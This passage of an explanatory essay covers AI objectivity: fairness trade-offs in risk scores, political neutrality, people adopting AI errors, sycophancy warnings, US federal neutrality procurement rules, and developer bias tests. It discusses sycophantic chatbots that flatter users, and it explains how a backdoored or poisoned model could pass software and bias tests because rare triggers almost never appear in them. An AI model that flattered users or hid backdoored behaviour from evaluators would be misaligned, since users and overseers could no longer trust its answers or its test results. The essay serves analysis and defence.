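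For the same reason, an employer could be liable for a hiring program that an attacker had poisoned, even if the employer did not know about the attack. A rejected applicant would have to show the program's effect on a protected group, but not who planted the data. These laws would not help a manufacturer whose rival had planted data praising the rival's product, because they cover only discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and sex, in certain areas of life.

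## What this means for treating a model as objective

Discrimination law concerns whether a decision puts some group at an unjustified disadvantage. People often want an AI model to be objective, which is a broader demand. They may mean that its statements are true, that it treats like cases alike, that it takes no side, or that nobody's interests shaped it. A model can have one of these qualities without the others, and its dependence on data affects each differently.

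### Four meanings of "objective"

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A model still learns many truths this way, because most text on subjects like the boiling point of water is correct. It tends to be less accurate on subjects where reliable text is scarce or someone has planted falsehoods. But the truth of a statement does not depend on its source, so a model that learned from propaganda that Canberra is the capital of Australia is still right.

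Treating like cases alike means ignoring irrelevant differences. Two loan applicants who differ only in their names should get the same decision. A model can learn to use any difference that helps it predict its target, but the data do not determine which differences it should use. For example, an insurer can learn from its records that young drivers have more accidents, but not whether it is fair to charge them more.

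A model can be consistent and still take sides, as when a chatbot recommends the same product to everyone. Phan and colleagues make a similar point about people, saying that someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. A chatbot can also favour a side without stating an opinion, for example through the order in which it gives facts. Saying that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims leaves a worse impression than saying that it contained controversial claims but was well received.

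People's interests shape every trained model. Companies and governments write much of the training text, and some of it reaches users as prose that seems neutral. Developers also select and rate examples for their own purposes. Models differ in whose interests shaped them, how strongly, and whether a user can find out. These interests do not always make the answers worse. For example, a company that sells maps has a good reason to make them accurate.

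### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Treating like cases alike may look like a purely technical goal, but reasonable definitions of it can be incompatible. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again, and the two groups it assesses have different rates of rearrest:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
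| Flagged by the program | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of rearrested people the program missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of other people it wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. Yet among people who were not arrested again, those in group A were four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged. The court could make the two rates equal at 20 per cent by flagging 12 more people in group B who would not be arrested again. Only 16 of the 32 flags in group B would then be right, so a judge would have reason to take a flag in that group less seriously.

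No cleverer program can avoid this conflict unless it stops making mistakes. If *p* is the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of flags that are right and *m* the share of rearrested people the program misses, the share of the others it wrongly flags is:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, the result must differ between them, unless every flag is right or the program catches nobody.

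This arithmetic bears on a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and called it biased. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that such a gap arises when a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups but the groups reoffend at different rates. A 2017 version of the paper confirmed that COMPAS roughly met that standard but had unequal error rates. Both sides of the dispute had described the tool correctly but disagreed about what fairness requires.

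Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of flags. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30 per cent are arrested again, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who are arrested again have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.
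- **Balance for the negative class.** People who are not arrested again have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.

Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people arrested again, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives:

*x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the example, *x* must equal 1 − *y* for group A and a quarter of 1 − *y* for group B. Both can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Otherwise, the tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal rates of rearrest. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

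Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and the choice depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Wrongly flagging people does great harm if they go to jail, but missing people may be worse if a flag leads to an offer of help. The theorem also takes the groups' rates as given, although courts record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing.

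### Whether any model can be neutral

No model can be free of values, because people must decide which data to collect, what the labels mean and what the model should predict. Collecting more data doesn't remove these decisions, since people still have to choose what to record. The decisions require judgements about what matters, because different options benefit different people. For example, more Black patients qualified for extra care when a hospital algorithm predicted illness than when it predicted cost.

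That argument is sound, but a model's answers can still be true. Values determine which question the model answers and which errors its developers tolerate. For example, a charity that counts malaria cases instead of baldness cases has judged malaria to be more important, but its count can still be exactly right. Values have a larger role when there is no agreed right answer, as in ranking job applicants, because the choice of target reflects a view of what makes a good employee.

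Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that nobody can be fully neutral, in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. In their view, there is no neutral point between left and right because moderate views are political too, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on contestable values such as tolerance. They add that nobody could verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's intentions are hidden. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased reply.

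The point about moderate views is a stronger objection to a chatbot that always recommends a compromise than to one that only describes each side's case accurately. The argument about verification leaves out that people can measure how a model handles matching requests from opposing sides. This comparison cannot prove neutrality, because someone has to decide which requests match. For instance, Phan and colleagues pair gun control with Second Amendment rights, and a campaigner on either side might object to the pairing. But the comparison can still show that one model is more even-handed than another.

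Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it. In response to a single question, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the question by saying something related, present all reasonable views, or answer and disclose its bias. A whole system can give everyone the same answer, match each user's politics, or publish a description of its overall slant. The last approach is to have many models with different slants on the market.

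All of these methods have drawbacks. A refusal might keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Avoiding a question can also be slanted. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, replying that the current share is 30 per cent may sound like an endorsement of it. A model that presents every view can make a poorly supported claim look as credible as a well-supported one. Some of the methods also conflict, such as giving everyone the same answer and matching each user's politics, so asking a developer to make a model "more neutral" does not specify what it should do.

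Neutrality can also conflict with truth. A model asked whether vaccines cause autism should say no, even in a country where political parties disagree on the answer. Such cases are easy when the evidence is overwhelming but much harder when it only favours one side, because an even-handed answer may then mislead and a direct one may look partisan.

### Why a model may still be easier to trust than a person

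Bias is easier to measure in a model than in a person. Researchers can give a model the same loan application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name and starting a new conversation each time so that the model has no record of the earlier versions. A loan officer would soon notice the repetition and might behave differently.

Models can also be easier to correct than people, because nobody can retrain all of a country's loan officers or doctors the way a model can be retrained. A little extra training made Qwen's political language much more balanced. Changing what the hospital algorithm was trained to predict removed most of its bias, whereas review by doctors made little difference.

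These advantages depend on a developer looking for the bias and wanting to remove it, and they may not last. In Phan and colleagues' tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 per cent for balanced language, the highest of the commercial models, but Grok 4.3 scored only 25.2 per cent. A customer who relied on the earlier model's score could have been badly wrong about Grok 4.3. A widely used model can also do more harm than one prejudiced official. An applicant refused by one loan officer can try another bank, but that will not help if every bank uses the same model.

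For some questions, people do not have to trust the model. Mathematicians can have a model write a proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, a program that confirms that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the proof passes, it is correct even if the model learned from a poisoned corpus. People still have to choose which theorems are worth proving and check that the formal statement means what they intended. They also have to trust the checker, but its core is far smaller and easier to inspect than a language model.

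Software tests offer weaker protection because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A model with a backdoor could write a program that passes every test and still contains a security flaw. Advice, summaries and recommendations are even harder to check. A reader can quickly compare a quotation with its source, but would have to know the subject to notice that a summary left out an embarrassing fact.

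### Whether people think AI is objective

Some people turn to chatbots because they expect them to be impartial. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for personal advice, cites nine participants who described AI as unbiased, neutral, logical or objective, and only two who gave bias as a reason not to use a chatbot. These counts come from a small group and do not show how common the belief is. *For Me or Against Me?* found in four studies that people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer if it came from AI than if it came from a person.

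People can also mistake agreement for objectivity. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined conversations in which people told chatbots about personal conflicts, including chatbots that flattered the user. One comment it gives as an example of perceived objectivity praised the AI's answers as sympathetic and "free from bias".

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people adopt an AI system's errors. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue showed an invented disease. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system above each picture. The recommendations were right for most pictures but always wrong for those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light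 ones.

The researchers then switched the system off to see whether its influence lasted. The table shows how often participants misclassified the 40/60 pictures in two of the experiments, which had 199 and 197 participants.

| Order of the phases | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: with AI, then without | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: without AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
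| Third experiment: with AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the system kept making its mistakes after they lost access to it. Even when people did the task alone first, their error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent once the system's recommendations appeared. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of those who used the system reported that it made errors, as did about 81 per cent of participants in the third.

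Belief in the system's objectivity is probably only part of the explanation. In the second experiment, people who made more of these errors also rated the system as more accurate, but in the third there was no such relationship. Some participants may have followed the labels to save effort. They were not doctors and no patient's health was at stake, so error rates in a clinic could be very different. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that people became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased AI, including a widely used image generator.

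Warnings can help with this kind of task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated the test with 198 people and told half of them that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warned participants misclassified about 17 per cent of the pictures the system got wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for the others. After the system was switched off, the figures were about 14 and 28 per cent. In a further experiment with 243 people, however, warned participants still made more errors than those who worked without AI.

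A warning did less to reduce the influence of advice about personal conflicts. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They rated the chatbot 0.11 standard deviations less objective than people who saw no banner did. But they were not significantly less sure that they were in the right, or significantly more willing to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small effect on how sure people were.

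The difference between the tasks may explain these results. People can look at the picture of a tissue sample again if they doubt a recommendation about it, but they have no similar way to check a chatbot's account of a quarrel, and they may like the answer. If so, telling users that a model might be slanted will help most where they can check its answers.

### Neutrality as a condition of US government contracts

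In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily find out about them.

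The order itself is not ideologically neutral. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and its examples of bias all concern race, sex or gender, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Its ban on developers' conduct covers only what they do "intentionally", so a slant that a model picked up by accident from a corpus, or from an outsider's poisoning, would not breach that ban. It could still breach the requirement that the model be neutral.

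The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and to put the principles into new contracts for language models. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of how a model answers paired political prompts. The guidance sets no pass mark. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

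The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. This resembles Fisher and colleagues' proposal that a system be open about its slant. Disclosure is easier to enforce than neutrality because an agency can check whether a vendor has handed over a document, while reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral.

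The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has turned the principles into a contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary of the June draft, notes that the GSA had dropped an explicit reference to DEI. The draft also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before they had to pay for removing a model. But according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, it was stricter than the March version in requiring contractors to ensure compliance, rather than only make commercial efforts to comply. If Fisher and colleagues are right, a contractor cannot guarantee full neutrality.

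Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested, then issued the clause in October. It takes effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

### Developers' own tests

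OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically charged. A language model graded the answers for faults such as expressing a political opinion as the tested model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

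That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most requests to ChatGPT are not about politics. If 1 per cent of requests were political, up to 1 per cent of the political answers could be biased. The figure also depends on how well the grader detects bias.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and measured whether a model helped both equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, compared with 97 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The newer GPT-5.5 did well on a similar test used by Phan and colleagues but much worse on their measure of balanced language, so a model can help both sides about equally and still describe one of them more kindly.

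Phan and colleagues point out that each such choice of words may be defensible by itself, so the bias appears only when someone compares many answers, which developers can do but a user who asks one question cannot. A test in English would also miss much of the slant towards China's government that appears when people ask in Chinese, and a test built around American parties may reveal little about how a model treats Indian politics. A perfect score for even-handedness would not show that the answers were true, since a model could mislead both sides equally.

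Tests of this kind are especially poor at finding backdoors. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. Anthropic's test contains 2,700 requests, and if they were a random sample of ordinary ones, the chance that at least one would include the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 per cent

A chatbot that answered a billion requests a day would receive the same trigger about 10,000 times daily. If the trigger appeared once in the test, it would change the average score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. A trigger made of a secret string of characters would almost certainly never appear in the test.

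A vendor could therefore honestly submit excellent test results for a poisoned model. Knowing where the training data came from would give a government buyer another way to check for problems, but the federal guidance does not require vendors to disclose it. A vendor can meet the minimum requirement by summarizing the model instead of the data.
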